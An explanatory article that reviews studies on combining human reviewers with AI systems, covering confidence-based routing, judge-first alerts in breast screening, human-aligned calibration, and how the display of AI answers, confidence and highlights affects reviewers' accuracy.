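In 2026, Shi and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of these ideas. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, with questions such as whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which facts about a culture were true. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, who made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item without help, three others judged it with one kind of AI assistance, and another three judged it with a second kind. The most common answer in each group counted as the human answer.

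The unassisted people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true of 15.5%. A perfect router, which uses the correct answer whenever either gives one, would therefore have reached 78.0%. If the errors had been independent, the people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of items, so the two failed together more often than chance would predict. With Gemini 3 Flash, the people were right and the model wrong on 13.2% of items, and a perfect router would have reached 76.6%.

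People were more useful partners than a second model. On the test items, a perfect router choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for either model paired with people. The two models' successes and failures were more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's (0.41). On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though people were less accurate overall.

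Sonnet's figures also give the values for the review-value rule. People were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong (*r*) and wrong on about 24% of those it got right (*h*). If these rates had been the same across all items, deferring an item would have helped only when Sonnet had more than a 39% chance of being wrong.

The researchers looked at items on which at most three of a model's five sampled answers agreed, a sign of low confidence. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these items, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times on questions about culture, but people were right only 11 times and Sonnet 17 times on reasoning puzzles. Low agreement among the sampled answers was therefore a reason to ask people about the culture questions but not the puzzles.

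A visible feature of the answer, such as how many options Sonnet marked as true, was sometimes more informative. The questions about culture allowed several true answers, but most had only one. When Sonnet marked several as true and people disagreed with it, people were right in 96 cases and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, people were right in 20 disagreements and Sonnet in 133. A router could use this pattern, though it may exist only in this dataset.

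### Why the routers gained so little

Shi and colleagues tested three ways of choosing between the human and the AI answer:

- choose the answer with the higher confidence after calibration
- choose the human answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold
- predict from both confidence scores whether each answer is right, and choose accordingly

The study tested these policies in 260 configurations, which varied in confidence signal, calibration method, dataset and pairing of people and models. For each configuration, it used the policy that did best on the test items, which makes the results look better than they would in practice. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

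That comparison is demanding, because the better source differs between datasets and a company might not know in advance which one it is. Over all 3,163 test items, choosing the more confident answer raised accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%, so this policy achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain. Routing by confidence did help in a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

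Weak discrimination is one reason for the poor results. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the three people. A router that compares two such scores often picks the wrong source. Recalibrating the scores did not solve this.

Confidently wrong answers were another reason. On unsafe tasks for the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people got right. The policy of choosing the more confident answer broke ties in the model's favour, so it kept the model's wrong answer on all 39. Some policies rarely chose the human answer. With Gemini, the policy that predicted whether each answer was right always chose the AI's answer and missed all 418 possible corrections.

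The researchers also trained a router directly on who had been right, as in learning to defer. They trained it on 794 questions, using the internal activations of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The router sent 95.8% of the test items to people, which led to only 13 more correct answers than sending every item to people would have. Qwen was much weaker than people on several datasets, so a router for a stronger model would need to be more selective.

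Having a language model read each question and decide who should answer it also did not work. Shi and colleagues based the model's instructions on patterns from an earlier study, such as people being better at noticing manipulation. The router was 4.6 points more accurate than the AI alone at detecting deception but 6.9 points less accurate on the questions about culture. Rules about who is better at which tasks may need to be based on the same kind of cases the system will handle.

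### How assistance reduced human corrections

One form of assistance showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. The other had Gemini divide the question into smaller ones and fill in the answers it was confident about. Total human accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But people corrected far fewer of the model's errors:

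| | Right where the model was wrong, without help | Right where the model was wrong, with help | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

With the list of answers, the opportunity falls from 12.7% to about 7% of items, so even a perfect router would reach about 72% accuracy instead of 78%. This loss doesn't show up in total human accuracy because people also copied more of the model's right answers, which a router could have taken from the model anyway.

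On the deception items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but its list included the right one, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. In one case, a trading agent had bought shares after insider tips and told its manager about the tips. All three unassisted people correctly judged the message not to be deceptive, while all three who saw Sonnet's list judged it deceptive, though with less confidence than the unassisted group. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to defer this item to people, but that would have corrected the error only if they had not seen the list.

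These comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the drop. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. Each form of assistance also used a different model, so differences between them could come from the method, the model or both. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. This may partly explain why the list of answers lowered human accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

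Shi and colleagues' results may not apply as well to easier cases, because the study left out datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more. The models therefore made far more errors than most companies would accept in a product. The reviewers were crowd workers, and specialists might correct more errors and change fewer right answers to wrong ones. At the crowd workers' rates, reviewers checking the 400 most suspicious cases in the running example would correct about 55 errors and introduce about 59. They would probably introduce fewer errors on easier cases, but a company would have to measure this with its own reviewers.

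## Alerting after the reviewer has made a first judgement

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people corrected far fewer of the model's errors when they saw its possible answers before judging. In a judge-first procedure, the reviewer first judges the case without help and records the judgement. The system then compares this judgement with its own and raises an alert only if the two conflict and it is confident.

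Alerting reviewers after they have made a first judgement keeps that judgement independent and removes alerts that would repeat what they already know. In an invented example, a monitoring system flags 100 cases, 40 of which contain a real problem. The reviewer, working alone, has already marked 30 of the real problems and 10 of the false alarms.

| | Flagged cases | Real problems | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
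| All flagged cases | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Already marked by the reviewer | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Left to raise as alerts | 60 | 10 | 17% |

Alerting only on conflicts removes 40 alerts without losing any problems, because the reviewer had already found the 30 problems those alerts flagged. Precision still falls from 40% to 17%, because the reviewer and the alerting system both find the obvious problems, which no longer trigger alerts. The number of alerts per problem that the reviewer had missed is a better measure, and it improves from ten to six.

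Drug alerts also appear after a doctor has made a decision, yet doctors override most of them. A prescription doesn't show whether the doctor has considered a drug interaction, so a doctor who knows about it gets the same alert as one who overlooked it. Alerting after a first judgement works only if the reviewer's judgement answers the same question as the system's.

### Decision referral in breast screening

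In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds them suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed decision referral for this programme. It sets two thresholds on an AI model's suspicion score. The AI classifies examinations below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper threshold as suspicious, and leaves the rest to the radiologist.

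They simulated this on past examinations. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone was slightly worse than a single radiologist in both sensitivity (84.6% compared with 87.2%) and specificity (91.3% compared with 93.4%). But decision referral raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. The AI performed better on the cases where it was confident than on all cases, with an AUROC of 0.982 compared with 0.951.

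The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so a radiologist's sensitivity was measured against the cancers that the two original readers had found together. It therefore could not show whether the AI would find cancers that both readers had missed.

### The safety net in PRAIM

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested decision referral in routine practice. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, a German company, and had two features:

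- **Normal tag.** Examinations with very low suspicion scores carried a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist.
- **Safety net.** If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked. The radiologist could accept or reject it.

Only the safety net comes after the radiologist's first judgement. Even that judgement was not fully independent of the AI, because a radiologist who opened an examination without a normal tag knew that the AI had not confidently classified it as normal.

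An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer. This group contained 260,739 women:

| Step | Examinations | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI score triggered the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% of the group |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

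Some triggered alerts were not shown because an alert appeared only if a radiologist using the AI viewer had already judged the examination unsuspicious. By that definition, radiologists using the viewer had already marked the 1,726 examinations without a displayed alert as suspicious, so an alert would have been redundant.

Radiologists found about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. This precision is low, but the alerts concerned women whose mammograms a radiologist had just judged unsuspicious. The single-radiologist accuracy that Leibig and colleagues report implies that about one in 1,200 such women has a cancer that double reading would find. The safety net therefore flagged women at roughly a hundred times that risk.

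Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts (1,156), although the simulation had assumed that they would accept all of them. Some rejections may have spared women unnecessary tests, but others may have led to a missed cancer. Even with the consensus conference as a further filter, 337 women came back for tests after an accepted alert and were not diagnosed with cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong. For 152,970 of the women, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other could have sent the examination to the consensus conference without an alert. Even when both used it, one of them might have found the cancer unaided. The 204 is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the number of additional cancers detected because of the safety net.

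### Detection and recall overall

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

On its own, the safety net can only add recalls, and the 541 recalls that followed accepted alerts amount to about 2 per 1,000 women. If the overall recall rate did not rise, something else must have offset them, perhaps the normal tag. The study tested the safety net and the normal tag together, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of alerting after a first judgement.

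Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers increased by 0.4 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. However, 142 of the 204 cancers found through the safety net were invasive.

Much of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination, and some used the AI viewer to read those tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially lacked a useful zoom function. The control group therefore contained more women with suspicious mammograms, which made unaided reading look better than it was.

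The researchers had not foreseen this and changed their analysis plan. They weighted the examinations to make the two groups comparable in AI tags and in the radiologists who read them. A placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect, gave a difference of 0.8%. But its 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it can't rule out a bias large enough to account for much of the 17.6%.

Vara also had a stake in the outcome. It funded the 2022 simulation, and members of its staff co-wrote PRAIM, including Stefan Bunk, whom Vara's *PRAIM* identifies as the company's chief technology officer. The researchers have published their anonymised data and code, so others can check the analysis.

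### Later evidence on interval cancers

Finding more cancers at screening is most useful if fewer appear later. A fall in interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, would suggest that the extra detections mattered. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years, including among women whose radiologists had rejected an alert. They do not appear to have published these results by October 2026.

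MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with nearly 106,000 participants, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial established that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, but not that it was better. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results, and says that AI reduced reading work by 44%.

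MASAI used AI to decide which examinations needed one radiologist and which needed two, so it did not test PRAIM's safety net. A closer match is a study by Ng and colleagues, cited by Eisemann and colleagues, that used AI as a third reader. The AI could send examinations to arbitration, which led to additional cancer diagnoses, mostly of aggressive tumours. Arbitration avoids asking radiologists to overrule themselves, but it requires another person.

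### Alerts that depend on what the person expects

A reviewer's first judgement is direct evidence of what they have noticed. A system can also estimate this from what the reviewer has already been told, then leave out of an alert the information they can fill in themselves.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested this with 114 people who monitored four simulated drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery levels and altitudes, and participants had to click any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Before each scene, participants received a briefing that covered either about 75% or about 30% of the problems.

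Half the participants had an assistant that announced each problem in full, in the order they occurred, until it ran out of speaking time. The others had a planner that took the briefing into account. If a participant expected drone 3's battery to fail, the planner could say "battery low" without naming the drone. It used the time saved to announce other problems.

| | Full alerts in order | Planner |
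|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught after a 30% briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Problems caught after a 75% briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Unbriefed problems announced | 38.3% | 94.1% |

The advantage after the fuller briefing could be due to chance. Participants benefited most when they knew least, because the planner announced far more of the problems they did not expect.

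Participants rarely misunderstood the shortened alerts. They clicked a correct number first 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29% expected from the wording alone. By the end of the scene, they had found an intended problem after 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after a shortened alert ended, but the alert itself was 1.1 seconds shorter, so they still responded about half a second sooner.

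Shortening the messages may not have been the main cause of the improvement. The planner also selected which problems to announce and when, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these effects. Across the 20 scenes, the planner gave 49 messages and the other assistant gave 40. Even though one shortened message could refer to several problems, nine extra messages can't easily explain why the planner covered more than twice the share of unbriefed problems that the other assistant did. An assistant that announced unexpected problems first, but in full, might have achieved much of the same gain.

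The planner also had accurate information about each participant's briefing. In practice, a system would have to guess what a reviewer knows, and if it guessed wrong, it could fail to alert the reviewer to a problem or give an alert too vague to use. The judge-first procedure requires less guessing because the reviewer has already given an answer on the case.

### Confidence that fits the reviewer's own

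When a reviewer and an AI disagree, the reviewer has to decide how much weight the AI's confidence deserves. Ordinary calibration isn't enough for this. Suppose a fraud analyst rates each payment as low or high suspicion before seeing an AI's estimate of the chance of fraud, which is always 40% or 60%. In this invented example, the outcomes are:

| Analyst's suspicion | AI's estimate | Payments | Fraudulent | Actual fraud rate |
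|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Low | 60% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| High | 40% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| High | 60% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 payments it rates at 40% are fraudulent, as are 90 of the 150 it rates at 60%. The analyst's ratings are sensible too, because fraud is more common among the payments she rates as highly suspicious. But when her suspicion is low, a higher AI estimate means a lower chance of fraud. This could happen if the AI gives higher estimates to large foreign payments and the analyst knows that the customer is travelling.

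If an investigation is worthwhile above a 25% chance of fraud, she should investigate the low-suspicion payments at 40% and ignore those at 60%. An analyst who trusts higher estimates more would never follow this rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that such situations can arise even with perfectly calibrated confidence. They propose an additional requirement called human alignment. If *h* is the person's confidence in an outcome and *b* is the AI's, perfect alignment means that

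P(outcome | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(outcome | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

The outcome never becomes less likely when the person, the AI, or both are more confident in it. The person can then make the best decisions while giving more weight to higher AI confidence.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence. In the example, the AI's estimates would become 30% and 20% for low-suspicion payments, and 50% and 80% for high-suspicion ones. The right correction depends on the reviewer's confidence, which is available to the system because the reviewer judges first. The system could then alert the analyst to the low-suspicion payments with a 30% chance of fraud but not to those with a 20% chance.

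Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in existing data on four tasks, including recognising cities in photographs and detecting sarcasm. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers advised caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of its cards. Participants stated their confidence in their guess, saw the AI's confidence, and could then revise their answer. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. Among people whose first guess was wrong, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than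 those in the worst-aligned group. The groups also saw different evidence, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

A fairer test kept the same selection of cards and corrected the AI's confidence separately for each level of the participants' confidence. The correction reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but participants' final guess was the best one only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong for participants whose first guess was right but weak for those whose first guess was wrong, the group a conflict alert is supposed to help. The practical benefit has been small so far, though more calibration data might increase it.

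Alignment might also make it easier to learn when to trust the AI. Suppose a reviewer uses four levels of confidence and the AI uses 100. Without alignment, the reviewer may have to learn the best decision for each of 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, the reviewer needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each of their confidence levels. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, proved a mathematical version of this result. Using data from two earlier studies, they found that a learner that assumes perfect alignment can still do better when alignment is only approximate. But their learner is an algorithm that is given the correct answer after every case, and reviewers often aren't.

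Showing the AI's confidence can also change the reviewer's own confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. Some became more overconfident and then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions. Recording the first judgement before showing the AI's confidence protects that judgement, but the effect could still carry over to later cases.

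### Time, first readings and carelessness

The judge-first procedure does not reduce the work of the first reading. This is acceptable in breast screening, because radiologists already read every examination. In the running example, the company has 10,000 AI outputs a day and each reviewer can handle 128, so it would need 79 reviewers to judge them all.

A company could use the procedure only for the cases it already sends to reviewers. The reviewers would answer each question before seeing the AI's answer, which may take longer than just checking the AI's answer. They would also know the system had selected the case, so the company may need to mix in some ordinary cases to keep them from assuming the AI is wrong.

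The alerts added little reading time in PRAIM. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that triggered the safety net and 30 seconds for those that neither triggered it nor were tagged normal. If each of the 2,233 alerts added the 69-second difference, they took about 43 extra hours in total, or 13 minutes per cancer found. This is a rough estimate, since some of those examinations would have taken longer anyway, and it leaves out the consensus conferences and further tests.

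A more serious risk is that reviewers become careless because they expect the system to catch their mistakes. If they miss 13 of every 100 errors at first and alerts lead them to correct a fifth of those, about 10 remain. If they relax and miss 17 at first, about 14 remain after the alerts, which is more than the 13 they would have missed without alerts. The system might catch a larger share of careless mistakes than of difficult ones, which would reduce the harm.

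PRAIM doesn't show whether radiologists' first readings become less careful over time. Eisemann and colleagues note that the radiologists were still learning to use the software, so their behaviour could change. One way to watch for this is to compare how often the safety net is triggered with how often its alert is shown. Of the examinations that triggered the safety net, radiologists had already marked 44% before any alert appeared. If that share fell while the AI model and the mix of patients stayed the same, it would suggest that first readings were becoming less careful.

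## What to show the reviewer on a flagged case

An alert can come with the system's answer, reasoning, confidence, sources, or none of these. When a system flags its least confident answers, the flagged answers are also the least reliable, so these are the cases where showing the answer is most likely to mislead the reviewer. In the running example, the AI system is wrong on 3% of all its outputs but on 20% of the flagged ones.

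A judge-first procedure avoids this problem by hiding the system's answer until the reviewer has decided. The reviewer still needs evidence, though, and the system may have found useful sources even if it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### Sending the least confident verdicts to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Google DeepMind with a fact-checking task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, had given real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating counted as the truth.

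The researchers trained an AI model to check the same sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained what the evidence implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and used the most common verdict among the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

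The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also had 475 people from Prolific rate the sentences without AI help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the majority rating was right 80.6% of the time.

People were therefore less accurate than the AI overall, but not on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. There the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of people 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gives an accuracy of

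0.877 + (280 / 1,918) × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.877 + 0.016 = 0.893

or 89.3%. The gain is about 30 right verdicts. It is small because people took over only 15% of the sentences and were 11 percentage points better on those. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. However, other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky value.

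### Ten ways to present the AI's work

The researchers then tested whether the AI's output could help people judge the sentences on which its confidence was low. They split raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different part of the AI's output. Some saw only its web searches, or the searches and the quotations it had selected. Others saw combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw a "debate" consisting of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The researchers warned raters in the instructions that the AI could be wrong.

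The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| Shown to raters | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Searches and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Searches, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

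A figure caption in the paper gives accuracy without help as 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which matches the two columns on the right.

Searches with quotations were the only display that reliably raised accuracy. They raised it when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. The evidence is moderate (*p* = 0.023), and this was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If none of the displays had an effect, there would be up to a one-in-five chance of at least one difference this large.

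Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters more accurate when the AI was right but much less accurate when it was wrong. The drop reflects over-reliance, since many of the raters who erred would have been right without help. The two effects largely cancelled out, so the problem was not visible in overall accuracy.

The review-value rule helps compare the two displays. With searches and quotations, raters corrected 64% of the AI's errors (*r*) and spoiled about 21% of its right answers (*h*). With reasoning and verdicts as well, raters corrected about 45% and spoiled 14%. If these rates held for other sentences, the fuller display would produce more right verdicts only where the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. At that error rate, review by these raters gains only about one right verdict per 100 sentences with either display. It is therefore better to leave out the reasoning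 and verdicts for cases worth sending to these raters.

Showing the AI's confidence did not prevent over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw a label such as "low (65%)" next to the verdict still did worse than unassisted raters. Jain and colleagues conclude that showing a verdict with confidence or reasoning causes significant over-reliance, but showing the verdict alone does not. That difference may be due to chance, because at least one display without significant over-reliance had nearly the same estimated effect as the verdict with confidence.

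Two other displays produced accuracy that did not differ reliably from having no help. Raters who saw only the searches were right 68.7% of the time, and those who saw the debate were right 64.9%. The debate contained about twice as much text as the next longest display, so many raters may have ignored it.

Lack of effort did not fully explain the over-reliance. In a further test, raters earned double pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences the AI got wrong, this bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than the unassisted raters. All forms of help also made raters slower, which matters if review time is limited.

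### The 91.3% result and the effect of practice

In the paper's main result, the AI and people with searches and quotations together reached 91.3% accuracy. To get several ratings per sentence, the researchers opened this experiment to everyone in the pool, including people who had taken part before. The majority rating was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first experiment.

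This comparison credits the display with gains that may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings were from an earlier wave of the study. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. In a later wave, they had people from the same pool rate sentences with and without help:

| Who decided the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
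| People without help, first wave | 89.3% |
| People with searches and quotations, open to earlier participants | 91.3% |
| People without help, later wave | 90.3% |
| People with searches and quotations, later wave | 90.5% |
| People with everything, including confidence, later wave | 88.9% |

Practised raters without help thus achieved half of the apparent two-point gain. They gave fewer ratings per sentence than in the first wave, which probably made their majority vote less accurate. In the later wave, the difference between having quotations and having no help was about four sentences out of 1,918, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from the quotations.

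By then, the fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters were right more often on their own, so following the AI could replace more correct answers with wrong ones. They may also have learned to find good sources themselves, which would explain why the quotations stopped helping.

The comparison of ten separate groups is the better evidence for showing quotations, because those groups worked at the same time. It supports showing them to relatively inexperienced raters. A company that trains its reviewers well may gain little from doing so, but the quotations did not make practised raters less accurate.

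### Telling the reviewer that the AI deferred

A reviewer may also work differently after learning that the system was unsure. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Participants had to say whether a photograph contained an animal, which might be far away or camouflaged.

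The researchers recruited 198 people, each of whom judged 80 photographs that an AI model had deferred. For some photographs, participants saw a notice that the AI had deferred. For others, they saw the AI's prediction, both messages or neither. Each participant saw 20 photographs of each type. The figures for the AI's prediction in this table are calculated from the published averages:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
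|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% right | about 57% right |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but didn't know what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral notice led people to expect a hard photograph and concentrate more, but they did not measure how long people looked.

Showing the prediction without the notice did the most harm when the prediction was wrong. Accuracy on those photographs was 41.9%, compared with an average of about 51% in the other three conditions. Seeing the prediction increased agreement with the AI by 11.6 percentage points when people had low confidence in their own judgement and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. Hard cases therefore carry two risks, because the AI is more often wrong and the reviewer is more easily swayed.

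Whether showing the prediction lowers accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right about deferred cases. The researchers chose photographs so that it was right exactly half the time. Without the notice, showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. With the same effects, showing it would raise average accuracy if the AI were right about more than 63% of deferred photographs.

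That figure compares people who see the prediction with people who don't, so it doesn't show whether a review is worthwhile. If the AI were right about 80% of flagged cases, a reviewer who approved everything would also be right 80% of the time without correcting any errors.

The benefit of the notice may also fade. All 80 photographs had been deferred, but participants saw the notice on only half of them. A reviewer whose queue contains only deferred cases would see it every time and might stop noticing it. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets. They also tested two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs. The notice helped both, but its interaction with the prediction was slightly different.

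### Uncertainty stated in words

Instead of a notice or a percentage, a system can put its doubt into the answer itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people would rely on an answer that began with each of a range of phrases:

| Opening phrase | Would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
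| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Wording clearly has a strong effect on reliance, but it is hard to use precisely. Reliance differed by 16 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", which mean nearly the same thing. That difference could be due to chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Few of the phrases produced reliance between 10% and 50%, so a designer has little to choose from when an answer deserves some weight but not much.

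The effect of a hedge also depends on whether the reader can check the answer. If a flagged answer has an 80% chance of being right, "I'm not sure" is a useful prompt for a reviewer who can check it, but a customer who can't may reject an answer that is probably right.

These results concern people's willingness to rely on an answer, so they don't show whether people made better decisions. Better decisions depend on the hedges appearing on incorrect answers. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged only a quarter of their incorrect answers, so a designer shouldn't let the model choose the words. The system could instead choose the phrase based on a calibrated confidence score. Even then, a phrase at the start of a long answer doesn't show the reviewer which part to check.

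### Highlighting the part that needs a change

Highlighting can direct the reviewer to a particular word or number. The simplest method is to highlight the tokens that the model gave a low probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this with highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably have to change.

Low-probability tokens can be very different from the tokens predicted to be edited, because a low probability may only mean that the model had several good options, such as names for a variable. In one task, the model's code for converting a number to base 7 was almost right but added an extra "0" to every result. The low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "if", "else" and "return", while the predicted-edit highlights marked only the "0".

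Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three pieces of AI-written code, with a limit of ten minutes per piece. They had no highlights for one piece, low-probability highlights for another and predicted-edit highlights for the third. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code across the tasks.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
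| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests the final code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Programmers were reliably faster when the highlights marked predicted edits than when they marked low-probability code. The advantage over no highlights was weaker and could be due to chance, as could all the differences in tests passed. The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, because many programmers were still working when time ran out.

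The predicted edits were also better than a real product's would probably be. Vasconcelos and colleagues had other programmers correct the same code, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. The experiment therefore shows that highlights can help if they mark the right places, but it doesn't show that current systems can find those places.

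In interviews, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought could be distracting. They also wanted to know why the system had highlighted something. A good explanation can save reviewers a second search, but it can also lead them to overlook other errors. Deleting the extra "0" made the base 7 program pass all its tests, yet the corrected code still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover, which a programmer who fixed only the highlighted character would have missed.

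### Giving people only the uncertain parts

A system can divide a question into parts, answer those it is confident about and ask a person about the rest, whereas highlighting leaves the reviewer responsible for the whole answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this division with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions where the model's confidence was low.

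The procedure had four steps:

1. The model split the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answered each subtask and gave its confidence.
3. A person answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total.
4. The model combined all the answers into a final one.

On 122 test questions, the final answers were right 26.3% of the time when one person had supplied the missing parts. People who answered the whole question without help were right 28.4% of the time, and the AI alone 37.7%. The results varied greatly with the type of question. This table uses the majority answer of about three people per question:

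| Type of question | Questions | People without help | Divided between person and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require several searches | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Reading long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
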